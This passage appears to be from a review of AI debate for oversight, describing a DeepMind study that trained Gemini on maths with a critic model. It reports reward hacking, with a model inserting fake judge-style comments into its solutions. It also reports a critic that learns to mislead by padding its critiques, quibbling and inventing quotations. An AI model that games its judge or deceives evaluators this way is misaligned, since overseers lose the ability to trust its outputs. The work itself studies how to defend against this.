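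The best evidence comes from a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

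Alice writes a solution, and Bob, a copy of the same model, writes a critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes are in Alice's favor, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The team compared this with training Alice alone on the judge's votes, and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without Bob, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began adding comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

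With Bob, the judge remained able to tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the right answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and the team acknowledged that its statistics overstate how certain it is. But comparing peak accuracies leaves out debate's main practical advantage, which is that it reduces the risk of training too long. The team could find each peak because it knew the right answers. A developer who doesn't know them can't tell when to stop, and without a critic would risk training past the peak and losing accuracy.

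Bob was much less honest than Alice. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. He learned the same behaviour whether he was prompted to attack or to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, because only attacking earned a reward.

In early trials with no word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which persuaded the judge. The team fixed this by penalising critiques over a set length of 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in ways like this. But a short limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

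The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. The extra turn helped here, unlike in the story debates, perhaps because the judge could no longer work out the answer alone. However, Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics, so they were not a model of honest argument.

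A further test suggests why the central claim is hard to satisfy with this judge. The team rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her. He improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. That ability was therefore not enough to persuade the judge, and the team suspected that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

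Other researchers have changed the judge or kept the debaters separate from the model being trained. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two helper models argue for and against an answer to a science question. A weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and a stronger model is trained on the labels. Lang, Huang and Li's *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe it, trains the weak supervisor on material from strong debaters. Neither method tests whether debaters stay honest as they learn to beat each other.

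### Stability and cost

The 2018 paper raised the concern that self-play could cycle between honesty and lying. To check for this, the DeepMind team made Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Both improved at first. Bob's progress levelled off about a quarter of the way through training and Alice's at about 40%, with no clear sign of cycling.

To achieve this stability, the team cut each training update to a quarter of its usual size and limited the length of critiques. Stability alone isn't a sign of success, because Guan and Hou's much smaller models, trained in a different form of debate, had settled into play that gave the judge no useful information.

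The stable play that DeepMind found also differs from what the training claim predicts. Alice mostly tried to solve the problems correctly, but Bob attacked right and wrong solutions alike, partly because these rules gave him no honest way to win against a right solution. In the 2018 game, he could have given the same answer as Alice and competed to provide the more useful information. The result supports the narrower claim that debate training can improve the answers even when one debater is often misleading.

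When the team prompted Alice to give wrong answers, she soon learned to ignore the prompt during training, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. But the same happened when she trained without Bob, and a prompt is much easier to override than a dishonest habit a model has already learned.

Results differ somewhat on whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from improving the critic, whereas in early DeepMind trials, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The two groups used different models and tasks, and only DeepMind's result comes from training. A direct comparison would be valuable because a fixed critic would be simpler and would avoid teaching a model to write misleading critiques.

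The DeepMind result is mildly encouraging for the strength claim. On these problems, the model trained by debate was at least as capable as the one trained on the same judge's votes without debate, and its peak accuracy was 2.6 points lower than that of the model trained on the right answers. The second comparison matters less where debate is most needed, because nobody there has the right answers to train on. It is unclear whether the result would hold for research proposals or policy advice, where a judge can't work out a single correct answer.

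Debate training takes more compute than ordinary training. DeepMind's model needed more steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems and the updates were smaller. Using one model for both roles may also make each role harder to learn, but separate models would need twice the memory.

Small experiments are affordable in absolute terms. Wells and colleagues estimated that a 100-step run with 512 debates per step cost about $250. Arcadia Alignment's substitute for training cost about $500 per question because each question required more than 50,000 calls to a stronger model.
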